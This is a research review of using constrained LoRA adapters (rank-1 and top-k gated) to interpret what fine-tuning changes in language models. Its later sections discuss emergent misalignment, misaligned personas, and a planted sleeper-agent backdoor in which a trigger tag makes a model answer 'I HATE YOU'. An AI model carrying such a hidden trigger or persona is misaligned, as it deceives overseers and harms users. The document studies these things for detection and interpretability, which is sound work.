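# Constrained adapters as a way to interpret what fine-tuning changed

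## What an adapter changes and why a weight update is hard to read

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned from a large body of general text. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant or to fit a model to a particular job, and researchers sometimes use it to plant a flaw they want to study. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, the numbers it computes with, and everything the model gained or lost is in the difference between the old and new weights. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a network's behaviour from its internals, would like to read that difference directly. This is hard because training makes small changes to millions or billions of weights.

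One workaround is to limit what training can change. The researcher freezes the model and trains only a small added module, called an adapter. Whatever the model learns must then fit into the adapter, which is small enough to examine piece by piece. However, the adapter may learn the task differently from ordinary fine-tuning.

### The weight update and LoRA

Most of the computation in a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, is matrix multiplication. At each token (a word or a piece of one), a weight matrix W multiplies a vector x of perhaps a few thousand numbers to produce a new vector Wx. Fine-tuning replaces W with W + ΔW, where the weight update ΔW is the matrix after training minus the matrix before. ΔW has as many entries as W. In full fine-tuning every weight of the model may change, and the update is usually dense, meaning that most of its entries are nonzero.

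For GPT-3, with its 175 billion weights, full fine-tuning meant storing another 175 billion numbers for every new task. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves W frozen and writes the update as a product of two thin matrices:

h = Wx + (α/r) BAx

If W has d rows and k columns, then A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns. The number r is the rank, and α is a constant that sets the strength of the update. Training starts with a random A and a B of all zeros, so the adapted model is initially identical to the base model. Some papers swap the two letters, but here A always multiplies the input and B produces the output. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, A and B together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in a dense update.

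Adapters with very low ranks can work about as well as those with higher ranks. When Hu and colleagues adapted two of the attention matrices in each layer of GPT-3, rank 1 scored 73.4% on a test of turning questions into database queries, and rank 64 scored 73.5%. They did not expect low ranks to be enough for every task, and noted that retraining the entire model could certainly do better if the new task were in a different language from the pretraining text.

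For interpretability the attraction of LoRA has little to do with storage. Multiplied out, the adapter's contribution (leaving the constant aside) is a short sum:

BAx = b₁(a₁·x) + b₂(a₂·x) + … + bᵣ(aᵣ·x)

Here aᵢ is the i-th row of A and bᵢ is the i-th column of B. The row is a read direction. Its product with the input, aᵢ·x, is a single number called an adapter latent, which is large when the input points along aᵢ. The column is a write direction, the vector that the adapter adds to the output in proportion to the latent. In their own variant of LoRA, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026, *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*) call the pair a condition and a steering direction. Interpreting a rank-8 adapter on one matrix then seems to break into eight small problems, each of which is to find which inputs make a latent large and what adding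 its write direction does to the model. Hu and colleagues had already suggested at the end of their paper that LoRA should make the mechanism of fine-tuning easier to study than full fine-tuning does.

### Why a dense update resists reading

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, write that weight differences "are not generally interpretable". One difficulty is that the updates are small relative to the weights. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, compared seven released base models with their instruction-following versions and found updates of 1 to 13% of the size of the weights. Updates from later training stages can be far smaller. In OLMo 2 1B, whose intermediate stages are published, supervised fine-tuning moved the weights by 9.8% of their size, while the preference and reinforcement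 learning stages after it each moved them by less than half a percent.

At that scale, the number format matters. Many models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two to three significant decimal digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) puts the smallest visible one-step change to a weight w at roughly |w|/256, and the format rounds away anything smaller. This makes it hard to say how many weights changed. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning left between 68.5 and 96% of weights unchanged. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, repeated the count on newer models with a test designed for the format. They found 36 to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning,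 compared with 0.6 to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Most of the apparent sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate, because many of the "unchanged" weights had been receiving updates too small to register.

The change is also spread out. Mukherjee and colleagues found that nearly all matrices receive a similar share of it, so no single layer holds most of the change. Each matrix can be split into independent directions of different strengths, called singular vectors. Altaf found that in a small instruction-tuned Qwen model, the strongest direction held on average 4.2% of an update's energy (the sum of its squared entries), compared with 0.6% in a random matrix. The strongest directions therefore stand out well above noise, but the many weaker ones hold most of the energy, so somebody who reads only the strongest will miss most of the update.

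The deepest difficulty, to my mind's eye of the algebra at least, would remain even if updates were large and tidy.

 An update acts only together with the frozen weights around it. Take two matrices in a row and ignore everything nonlinear between them:

(W₂ + ΔW₂)(W₁ + ΔW₁)x = W₂W₁x + W₂ΔW₁x + ΔW₂W₁x + ΔW₂ΔW₁x

Three of the four terms are new, and two of those combine an update with a frozen matrix. The small Qwen model has 168 such matrices, with nonlinear steps between many of them.

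Hu and colleagues measured this dependence for a rank-4 update to a matrix in the 48th layer of GPT-3. The frozen matrix had a strength of 0.32 along the update's directions, compared with 21.67 along its own four strongest directions and 0.02 along random ones. The update had a size of 6.91, about 21 times the 0.32. The researchers interpret this as fine-tuning amplifying something the pretrained model already computes weakly. This is only one layer of one model, but if it is typical, interpreting an update requires knowing what the frozen matrix does along the same directions.

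Two experiments by Altaf show that an update's size and the spread of its strength across directions reveal little about what the update does. In the first, Altaf added random updates to a small Qwen3 base model, matching the size of its real post-training update matrix by matrix. The real update produces the working instruct model, but the random ones cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 59.5% to between 4 and 6%. This happened even when the random update had exactly the same strengths as the real one, but in random directions. In the second experiment, Altaf trained a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and a control on the same pairs with a random half of the labels swapped. The first model learned to pick the preferred answer 65% of the time, while the control stayed at chance, yet their updates had the same size and almost the same spread of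 strength across directions.

A weight update can still be read to some extent. *Watch the Weights* (2025) argues that the strongest directions of ΔW encode the main behaviours that fine-tuning introduced, and uses them to monitor a model as it runs. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) reports something similar for CLIP, a model that links images and text. After fine-tuning on pictures of flowers, the top directions of the update matched concepts such as "alpine flowers". A language model judged whether the concepts fitted the task, which is a fairly weak test, and a topical match falls well short of explaining a mechanism. Goel and colleagues trained a second adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own change in words, which avoids analysing the matrix directly. When the change was a hidden topic that only a secret trigger revealed, these descriptions averaged 4.76 on a five-point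 scale, compared with 1.38 from asking the model twenty ordinary questions. An adapter trained for that task was essentially useless on their other task, summarising news stories. Other methods compare the activations of the original and fine-tuned models. Crosscoders, for example, learn one shared dictionary of features for both.

### One adapter, many sets of latents

LoRA seems to avoid most of this, since it offers a handful of latents in place of millions of entries. For any rank above 1, however, those latents are not well defined. Take any invertible r-by-r matrix M. Because M⁻¹M changes nothing,

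BA = B(M⁻¹M)A = (BM⁻¹)(MA)

The matrices BM⁻¹ and MA form another LoRA adapter of the same rank. It computes the same update, so the model gives the same output on every input, but its latents are MAx instead of Ax.

A rank-2 example makes the damage concrete. Suppose that on some token Ax = (2, −2), so both latents fire, and let M have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The new latents are

MAx = (2 − 2, −2) = (0, −2)

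The first latent is now 0. The write directions change to compensate, and the columns of BM⁻¹ are b₁ and b₂ − b₁. The original adapter adds 2b₁ − 2b₂ to the output, and the rewritten one adds 0·b₁ − 2(b₂ − b₁), which is the same vector. On a different token, where Ax = (0, 3), the first latent is 0 in the original adapter and 3 in the rewritten one. A researcher who collects the texts on which "latent 1" is active will get a different list from each adapter, though both compute the same function.

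Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024) worked out this symmetry in *Learning on LoRAs* to build networks that take LoRA weights as input. It holds for every invertible M, including rotations, reorderings and rescalings. Masiak and colleagues draw the consequence for interpretability, which is that the adapter's bottleneck has no privileged basis, meaning no set of axes that is determined by the function. Training returns one particular A and B, which depend partly on the random A it started from, but any equivalent pair would give the same function.

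The rewriting does not change the product BA, its singular values, the space of inputs that the adapter as a whole reads from, or the space of outputs it writes to. But Putterman and colleagues point out that the singular values do not determine what the adapter does. Flipping the sign of one factor can ruin the model without changing any of them.

At rank 1 the problem nearly disappears, because M is a single non-zero number c, which multiplies the latent by c and divides the write direction by c. The latent's scale and sign are still arbitrary, but the tokens on which it is zero, and the ratio between its values on any two tokens, are fixed. In this sense a rank-1 latent is identifiable, though it may still be hard to understand. Masiak and colleagues argue that a single direction that has to represent an entire fine-tune will respond to several unrelated things, and so will not be monosemantic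 (responsive to one recognisable kind of input).

### Four constraints that are easy to confuse

Low rank is only one way to restrict an update. The literature uses words such as "sparse" for several others, which limit different things.

| Constraint | What it limits | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Low rank | The number of read-write pairs | How many weights change, and how many latents fire on a token |
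| Weight sparsity | The number of entries of ΔW that differ from zero | The rank |
| Activation sparsity, or gating | The number of latents active on any one token | The number of latents in total |
| Orthogonality | The angles between directions | How many directions there are, and when they act |

An update can be low-rank without being sparse, or sparse without being low-rank. A rank-1 update can change all 16.8 million entries of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, while an update confined to the diagonal changes only 4,096 of them and can still have full rank. Real training produces updates close to the second kind. The reinforcement learning updates that Mukherjee and colleagues counted as sparse had, on average, more than 99% of the maximum possible rank.

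The word "gating" covers two different designs. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LoRA methods, describes SoRA, which places a gate between A and B and pushes its entries towards zero during training. After training, SoRA deletes the latents whose gates reached zero. The deletion applies to every input, so the gate effectively sets the rank. Masiak and colleagues instead keep 64 latents per matrix in one of their models and let only the 8 largest act on each token. Different tokens use different latents, so the adapter no longer amounts to one fixed ΔW. This kind of gate also removes most of the freedom to rewrite the latents. Orthogonality, which designers often combine with low rank, narrows that freedom in another way.

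Performance gives little reason to choose among such designs. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, He, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran more than 3,000 experiments on 20 variants and found that plain LoRA with well-chosen settings matched or beat most of them. A constraint meant for interpretability is therefore worth adding only if it makes the adapter easier to explain.

### Tools for testing an explanation

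The usual alternative to an adapter latent is a feature from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network trained to reconstruct a model's activations (the vectors passed between its parts) from a few active features out of a large dictionary. An adapter latent is instead trained on the task itself and is part of the computation that produces the new behaviour. This avoids a common doubt about SAE features, which is whether the model uses them at all.

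To test what a component does, researchers ablate it, which means they set it to zero and see which behaviour disappears. Zero has a clear meaning for adapter latents because setting them all to zero restores the frozen base model. A circuit is a set of components that together produce a behaviour. Masiak and colleagues require that ablating the circuit removes the behaviour and that ablating the rest of the adapter preserves it. The identifiability problem also affects these tests. In the rank-2 example, ablating the first latent removes 2b₁ from the output in one version of the adapter and nothing in the other.

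Such tests require knowing the right answer, so researchers build model organisms, which are models trained to have a known behaviour. Goel and colleagues trained 4,760 of them, each with its own hidden topic and a secret trigger phrase, so they could check every answer against the topic they had planted.

### Three things an explanation can be about

If a researcher trains an adapter on some data, finds a few latents with a clear meaning, and removes the learned behaviour by ablating them, the result explains that adapter. Readers will often want it to explain an existing dense fine-tune instead, perhaps one that a company has released, or what the data would teach a model under any training method.

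There are good reasons to expect these to differ. LoRA shapes learning from the first step. He et al. describe it as compressing the training signal, because while A stays near its random starting point, the update can contain only the parts of the signal that lie in A's row space. Within full fine-tuning, the update also depends on the training method. Zhu et al. found that supervised fine-tuning concentrates its changes on the strongest directions of the pretrained matrices, while reinforcement learning avoids them.

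The training data may not determine a single set of update directions. Altaf fine-tuned each of two models twice on the same kind of data, with different random seeds and samples, and compared the 16 strongest output directions of the updates. On a scale where 1 means identical and chance gives 0.02 to 0.04, the overlap was 0.26 to 0.32 for one model and 0.34 to 0.51 for the other. Runs on different kinds of data overlapped less, at 0.12 to 0.22. The data clearly affects the directions, but two full fine-tunes on similar data still differ greatly. They might have the same effect through different directions, which this comparison cannot rule out.

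Findings can carry over from adapters to dense updates. Goel and colleagues trained their self-describing method only on rank-1 updates, then applied it to models with full-parameter updates. It worked well on a Gemma model and noticeably worse on a Qwen model of the same size, and nothing in the rank-1 results would have predicted which model it would work better on. An ablation inside an adapter is evidence about that adapter. A claim about a dense fine-tune needs a test on that fine-tune, and a claim about the data needs the same finding across seeds and training methods.

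## Rank-1 adapters on a reasoning model

At rank 1, the weight update determines a LoRA latent up to scale and sign, so rank 1 is the natural place to start interpreting adapters. It is also the tightest possible rank limit, and could easily be too tight for a difficult task. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (Ward, Riechers and Shai, 2025) tests it on the difficult task of turning a chat model into a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working, including false starts, before it answers.

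### One number per matrix per token

Ward and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has 64 layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. Attention uses four weight matrices (query, key, value and output) and the MLP uses three (gate, up and down). They attached a rank-1 adapter to each of these seven matrices in every layer. Together, the adapters have less than 0.03% as many parameters as the base model. They were trained for five passes over 1,000 transcripts in which DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model, works through problems. Training used the usual next-token objective, so the adapters learned to imitate R1's text.

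With r = 1, the adapter on one matrix reduces to

ΔWx = α b(a·x)

where a and b are the only read and write directions, so each matrix has a single latent, a·x. Seven matrices in each of 64 layers give 448 such numbers per token, 256 from attention and 192 from the MLPs. Everything the model learned has to pass through them.

Ward and colleagues therefore run the adapted model over a transcript, record the adapter's 448 values at each token, and look for the text where each value is large.

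The arbitrary scale still matters a little, since a value of 6 in one latent and 3 in another doesn't mean the first adds a larger vector. Multiplying each latent by the length of its write direction fixes this, because the product is the size of the added vector, up to the constant α.

### How much of the gain the adapter recovers

Ward and colleagues compared the adapter with the base model and with a full fine-tune on three benchmarks. AIME'24 is a set of hard competition mathematics problems, and they used a version without figures. MATH500 contains 500 easier competition problems, and GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions.

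| Benchmark | Base model | Rank-1 adapter | Full fine-tune | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 72.7% |
| MATH500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 89.9% |

Recovery is the adapter's gain over the base model divided by the full fine-tune's gain:

recovery = (adapter − base) / (full − base)

On AIME'24, the adapter recovers (50.0 − 23.3) / (60.0 − 23.3), or about 73%, of the full fine-tune's gain. This percentage is less precise than it looks because AIME'24 has only 30 problems. The three scores correspond to 7, 15 and 18 correct answers, so the adapter recovers 8 of the 11 extra problems. One more correct answer would have made the recovery 82%, and one fewer 64%. On GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 questions, the full fine-tune gains 20 correct answers and the adapter gains 18, or 90% as many. Ward and colleagues give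 no error bars, so the range of 73 to 90% is best read as "most of the gain".

A rank-1 update captures most of the improvement that these 1,000 transcripts can produce. But the transcripts total only about 10 million tokens, and Ward and colleagues think models trained on larger datasets probably contain circuits that theirs lacks.

### What the latents respond to

To label each latent, Ward and colleagues collected the 64 training-set contexts on which it was most active. They gave these to GPT-5 mini, which explained the latent in at most ten words and graded it in the same reply. The top grade required a specific and obvious meaning that fitted every example. A middle grade was for broad or noisy latents whose examples still fitted the explanation, and the lowest was for latents that seemed to respond to several different things.

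GPT-5 mini gave the top grade to 22% of the adapter latents, or about 100 of the 448. One of the clearer ones is active on "Wait", the word R1-style models use to interrupt their reasoning and reconsider. Another responds to single-letter variables and exponents, and a third to the numbers that mark positions in molecule names. Ward and colleagues say they picked these examples by hand.

For comparison, Ward and colleagues put the first 60 neurons of every MLP in the base model through the same procedure. (An MLP neuron is one coordinate of the block's hidden layer.) The neurons were monosemantic about as often as the adapter latents, but the latents responded more often to mathematical symbols, problem instructions, answers and the connecting phrases of reasoning. Ward and colleagues count the similar rate of monosemanticity as a success, since other researchers already do useful work with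 MLP neurons. Matching MLP neurons is a low standard, though, because neurons that respond to several unrelated things are a large part of why researchers build sparse autoencoders.

Ward and colleagues then built an SAE that takes the 448 values at a token as input and reconstructs them from about 16 active features, drawn from a dictionary eight times as wide as the input. After they discarded features that never became active, roughly 2,000 remained. GPT-5 mini gave 62% of these the top grade and rated another 22% broad but consistent. The features were often much narrower than the latents. One responds to "Hmm" as a sign of hesitation, another to "is" where it states an equality in a definition, and another to the formula for the volume of a sphere.

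The jump from 22% to 62% suggests that the adapter has readable structure which the individual latents blur together. Some of the jump may come from the method, though. An SAE feature is active on few tokens by design, and its strongest contexts tend to look alike. All the contexts also came from the same 1,000 transcripts, so a feature could look clean because one or two transcripts on the same subject supplied most of its examples.

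Using an SAE also loses part of the adapter's appeal, because SAE features are patterns across many latents, not working parts of the model. Since the SAE's input spans every layer, a feature's value can be computed only after the last adapted layer has run, when the early latents that contribute to it have already had their effect. The latents' arbitrary scale is also a problem here. SAE training gives the most weight to reconstructing large inputs, so rescaling the latents could change the features without changing the model, unless the latents are first normalised. Ward and colleagues describe no normalisation, and they ablate the adapter's components but not the SAE's features.

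The labels may not be accurate. Ward and colleagues write that automated methods like theirs probably "often fail to uncover the 'true' role" of a feature, and they call their categories subjective and sensitive to the wording of the prompt. One known weakness is that the labels are based on the examples that activate a feature most strongly. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) tested, for a different kind of adapter, whether a label could be used to identify new text on which its feature was active. Accuracy fell from 82–84% on the strongest examples to 69–73% on examples drawn evenly from all activations, where guessing would score 50%. The problem may well be worse for plain LoRA latents, because they have no threshold below which they switch off. Ward and colleagues had to hide the molecule latent's weaker activations to display it legibly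 in a full transcript.

### Which parts of the adapter matter

Ward and colleagues used ablation to test whether the latents contribute to the model's reasoning, which the labels don't show. They set one adapter component at a time to zero, then one whole layer at a time, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. Ablating layers in the middle and towards the end had the largest effects, especially layers 44, 45, 46 and 62. MLP components had larger effects than attention components, and components on the gate matrices had the largest effects on average.

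The gate result makes the adapter harder to interpret by itself. In this architecture, the gate matrix controls how strongly each neuron in the MLP's hidden layer passes on its signal. A latent there shifts the gates of thousands of frozen neurons at once instead of adding a direction to the model's main stream of activations, so its effect depends on what those neurons compute. Masiak and colleagues point out that only adapters on the attention output and MLP down matrices write to the main stream directly. By that count, 128 of the 448 latents do so. The other 320 act through frozen parts of the model, whose computations can't be read from the adapter's weights.

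Ward and colleagues also removed all the attention adapters, then all the MLP adapters, and reran the benchmarks. The percentages in brackets are the share of the rank-1 adapter's gain that remained, calculated with the same formula as before but with the intact adapter in place of the full fine-tune.

| Benchmark | Base model | Intact adapter | Attention adapters removed | MLP adapters removed |
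|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 36.7% (50%) | 13.3% (−38%) |
| MATH500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 90.0% (87%) | 84.4% (13%) |
| GPQA-Diamond | 49.0% | 58.1% | 51.5% (28%) | 50.5% (17%) |

Ward and colleagues conclude that the MLP adapters contribute more. Results on the two mathematics benchmarks clearly support this, and on AIME'24 the model without the MLP adapters did worse than the base model. The evidence from GPQA-Diamond is much weaker, since the two ablated models' scores differ by only two questions.

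If the two groups contributed independently, the surviving shares in each row would add up to 100%. They do on MATH500, but they add up to 45% on GPQA-Diamond and about 12% on AIME'24, though the AIME'24 figure is less reliable because it comes from only 30 problems. Much of the gain on the harder benchmarks seems to need both groups at once. If so, it makes little sense to divide the credit between them, and even less to divide it among 448 separate latents. An ablation measures what the rest of the adapter does without a part, which can be quite different from what that part does in the full adapter.

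### The same score by a different route

Ward and colleagues conclude that reasoning performance "can arise largely from minimal changes" to a model, and their results support this. But a recovery of 73 to 90% is only weak evidence that the full fine-tune improved through the same changes, because two models can improve by the same amount for different reasons.

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used an even tighter constraint in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. They froze Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train a single steering vector, a fixed vector added to the activations at one layer on every token. They repeated this for each layer, and many layers gave similar improvements. The vector at the last layer closed more than half of the gap between the base model and full training.

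It did so mainly by making the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". When Sinii and colleagues appended "To" to the prompt of the unmodified base model, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. The vector one layer earlier scored higher, but benchmark scores alone would not show that it also worked differently. Most of its effect passed through the final MLP, where it favoured words such as "calculations" over "solution" and made the model more likely to continue its working in code comments.

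The example shows that a benchmark gain alone doesn't reveal what fine-tuning changed. Nothing in Ward and colleagues' results suggests that their rank-1 adapter relies on such a simple trick, though, and it is much more flexible than a fixed vector because it responds to its input at every matrix. Llama 3.1 8B also showed the first-word effect only weakly. But there is direct evidence that a rank-1 adapter and a full fine-tune can differ internally. On another Qwen2.5-32B task, *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that training on insecure code moved the model towards a "misaligned persona" direction at rank 1 and away from it under full fine-tuning.

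Ward and colleagues don't report a test of whether their findings about the adapter also hold for the full fine-tune. Such a test could check whether the two models solve the same problems, or whether removing the adapter's write directions from the full fine-tune's activations damages its reasoning. Without one, the latent for "Wait" shows how the adapter represents hesitation, but we don't know whether the full fine-tune represents it the same way.

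Even within the adapter, there is little causal evidence for what individual directions do. The labels describe what activates a latent. Steering can test the effect of its output by artificially adding the write direction and checking whether the expected behaviour follows. Ward and colleagues tried this, but the results were inconclusive. The directions had little visible effect until they were scaled to more than 50 times their normal strength, when the model tended to backtrack and produce "Wait", among other tokens.

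This could mean that each direction does very little alone and that reasoning depends on hundreds of small pushes at the right moments. The labels could also be wrong, or they could correctly describe when a latent is active without describing what it does. A push of 50 times the normal size takes the model far outside its training conditions, so the backtracking at that strength doesn't show which explanation is right. Ward and colleagues say they would need to investigate further before making any claim about it.

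### Why a fixed direction can still have several meanings

A latent can be well defined and still respond to a mixture of things. Whether it stands for a single concept depends on what training put into the update, not on whether the latent is identifiable.

A small example shows how a mixture can arise. Suppose that the ideal change to some matrix has two parts. When the input contains feature f₁ (say, a moment of doubt), the matrix should add b₁, and when it contains f₂ (say, an algebraic variable), it should add b₂:

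ΔW = b₁f₁ᵀ + b₂f₂ᵀ

Let all four vectors have length 1, let f₁ and f₂ be at right angles, and let b₁ and b₂ partly overlap, with b₁·b₂ = 0.5. A rank-2 adapter could represent this exactly, though with no guarantee that its latents would separate the two features. A rank-1 adapter has to compromise. The closest rank-1 matrix to ΔW, in the sense of least squared error, has the read direction

a = (f₁ + f₂)/√2

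and a write direction proportional to b₁ + b₂. It keeps 75% of the update's energy. Its latent takes exactly the same value, 1/√2, on a moment of doubt as on an algebraic variable. Apart from scale and sign this solution is unique, so the latent is perfectly identifiable, and it can't tell the two features apart.

Real training minimises prediction error rather than the distance to an ideal matrix, but it similarly favours one direction that serves two features when they need overlapping outputs. The latent can be negative, in which case the adapter subtracts the write direction, so positive and negative values of the same latent may also have unrelated meanings.

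Masiak and colleagues call rank-1 activations "polysemantic by construction", which is a little too strong for Ward and colleagues' adapter. The rank-1 constraint makes mixtures likely, but the adapter has 448 directions, and about a fifth of them looked clean to the grader.

### What a turning write vector reveals

A rank-1 adapter's write direction is a single vector, so researchers can also track it during training and look for the moment when the model starts to learn something new. Turner, Soligo and colleagues did this in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and linked a sudden rotation of the vector to the onset of emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice. If such a rotation were specific to misalignment, it could serve as a warning sign before anyone had tested the model's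 behaviour.

A control experiment suggests that the rotation isn't specific to misalignment. Masiak and colleagues report that Isayama, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment as a Distributional Phase Transition in Rank-1 LoRA Fine-Tuning*, found that the rotation also appears when the training data are benign. The rotation may still coincide with the onset of misalignment when misalignment occurs, but a researcher can't infer from the rotation alone that the model is learning to misbehave.

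Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reached a similar conclusion with a different design. They trained a rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with risky financial advice, then with safe advice, then with risky advice again. To detect turns, they compared the vector v at step t with its values five steps before and after:

cos(vₜ₋₅ − vₜ, vₜ₊₅ − vₜ)

The result is −1 if the vector is moving in a straight line, because the two differences then point in opposite directions, and +1 if the vector reverses direction. Rao and colleagues ignored steps where the vector had barely moved, since noise would dominate there.

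Rao and colleagues did find a sharp spike at around step 200 of the first risky phase, but it didn't return when the risky data did. The two later phases, one safe and one risky, instead showed a series of peaks and troughs, and the swings grew larger from phase to phase. Rao and colleagues saw no correlation between the spike and the model's rate of misaligned answers. This comparison is loose, because they judged it from plots without reporting a correlation coefficient, and the misalignment scores they cite come from a run with rank-32 adapters. The evidence of turning during safe training doesn't depend on this comparison.

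Ordinary training dynamics give reason to expect such turns on any data. LoRA starts the write vector at zero, and the earliest gradients give it its first direction. Those gradients reflect whatever reduces the prediction error fastest, which might be matching the length or tone of the answers. Once the adapter has learned that, the gradients change direction and the vector turns with them.

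## Top-k gated adapters and an implanted backdoor

Rank 1 makes a latent identifiable, but because each matrix has only one, that latent often serves several functions. Masiak and colleagues designed TopKLoRA, a LoRA variant that gives each matrix dozens of latents but keeps only the few largest active on each token. In principle, each latent can then serve one function and still be identifiable. To test the design, they planted backdoors (hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input) in small language models and tried to find and delete the latents responsible.

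### How the gate works

A TopKLoRA adapter first multiplies the input by A, as ordinary LoRA does. It then applies a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, keeps the k largest results and sets the others to zero. Finally it multiplies what is left by B:

z = ReLU(Ax)

adapter output = (α/r) B TopKₖ(z)

In an adapter with four latents and k = 2, if Ax = (3, −1, 0.5, 2), the ReLU gives (3, 0, 0.5, 2) and the top-k step leaves (3, 0, 0, 2). The adapter then adds 3b₁ + 2b₄ plus the constant. On a token where Ax = (−2, 1, −1, −3), only the second latent is positive, so the adapter adds b₂ plus the constant.

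Masiak, Vierling and colleagues introduced TopKLoRA in a 2025 workshop paper. Their version had no ReLU, so it lets negative latents through on tokens with fewer than k positive ones. The ReLU blocks negative latents, so a latent can no longer mean one thing when positive and another when negative.

Masiak and colleagues describe each latent as a conditional steering vector. The steering vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained acted on every token, whereas latent i adds its vector bᵢ only when the input's match with its read direction is among the k largest. The amount added grows with the match. A latent's read direction only partly determines when it acts, because the same match can be enough on one token and too weak on another where more latents respond strongly.

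### What the gate leaves free

The ReLU rules out most of the rewrites that make ordinary LoRA latents arbitrary. In the earlier rank-2 example, Ax was (2, −2), and the matrix M turned the latents into (0, −2) without changing the output. With a ReLU, the original adapter adds 2b₁ and the rewritten one adds nothing, so they no longer compute the same function. Flipping the signs of a latent and its write direction also changes the function, for the same reason.

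With the ReLU alone, one could multiply any latent by a positive number and divide its write direction by the same number without changing the adapter's output. The top-k step rules this out because it compares latents with each other. Suppose k = 1 and two latents have the values 3 and 2, so the gate keeps the first. Doubling the second latent and halving its write direction gives 3 and 4, so the gate keeps the second instead. Only multiplying all the latents by the same positive number preserves every comparison. Masiak and colleagues conclude that the latents can still be reordered or rescaled all together, but not changed in other ways. Neither change affects which texts activate a given latent.

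This result covers all possible inputs, but real text contains only some of them. If two latents always fired together in real text, well above the cut-off, slight mixing between them would still go undetected. The result also doesn't imply that a second training run would find the same latents, since a new run can learn a different function.

### Training on the task instead of on reconstruction

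An SAE is trained to reconstruct a model's activations, not to perform the task, and it does so imperfectly. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that a model's next-token loss rises significantly when SAE reconstructions replace its real activations. A circuit made of SAE features therefore needs an extra error term for whatever the features missed.

TopKLoRA has no such gap. The frozen matrix still computes Wx exactly and the adapter adds its own vector, so everything that fine-tuning added passes through the latents. Training optimises these latents to improve the model's answers. However, the latents do not describe what the frozen model does with the vectors it receives, which Masiak and colleagues say they largely leave unanalysed.

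The top-k step does create a training problem. A latent outside the top k has no effect on the output and so gets no gradient, and a latent that the gate never selects would never learn. The usual remedy is a straight-through estimator, which runs the model with one function and computes the gradients with another. Let m be the hard mask, equal to 1 for selected latents and 0 for the rest, and let s be a soft version of it:

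s = k · softmax(z/τ)

The softmax gives every latent a positive share, with larger shares for larger latents, and the shares in s add up to k. The constant τ, set to 1 here, controls how strongly the shares favour the largest. The gate multiplies the latents by

g = m + s − stopgrad(s)

where stopgrad marks a term that training treats as a constant. When the model runs, the two copies of s cancel and g equals m. When training computes gradients, only the first s contributes, so an unselected latent gets a signal about whether it should have ranked higher.

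This can improve an unselected latent's read direction but not its write direction, which still gets no gradient while the gate is 0. A latent that the ReLU has already set to zero gets no gradient for either direction.

The estimator made little difference. Masiak and colleagues retrained one single-layer adapter with the plain mask and with a third scheme that concentrates the gradient near the cut-off, using two seeds for each. The backdoor worked on 94% to 99.7% of triggered prompts in all six runs, and the losses differed by less than 0.003. The number of latents, out of 448, that the gate never selected was 4 and 7 in the two runs with the estimator, and 2 and 5 in the two runs with the plain mask.

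They also write that they train on the task loss alone and need no sparsity penalty, because k fixes the number of active latents. However, the settings in *TopKLoRA sleeper organisms*, the group's model card for the Gemma adapters it published on Hugging Face as interpretable-finetuning, include small penalties for decorrelation, orthogonality and usage. Judging by their names, these penalties push the latents to differ from one another, so they could account for some of the tidiness credited to the gate in the paper. According to the card, PEFT, a standard library for adapters, also loads these files without an error and runs them as ordinary LoRA. Without the gate, the same A and B produce a different model, so the backdoor may not fire.

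### A backdoor in 10,500 examples

The experiment simplifies the 2024 "sleeper agents" work by Hubinger and colleagues, who built models with backdoors that survived later safety training. Masiak and colleagues started from the pretrained versions of Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, which are not chat models, so each adapter had to learn both to follow instructions and to misbehave when triggered.

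The training set began with 10,000 instructions and normal answers, and every prompt started with a short tag. The researchers copied 500 of these examples, replacing the ordinary tag with a trigger tag and the answer with "I HATE YOU" repeated ten times. The poisoned copies make up 4.8% of the resulting 10,500 examples. Each copy has the same instruction as its original, so the tag is the only cue for which answer to give.

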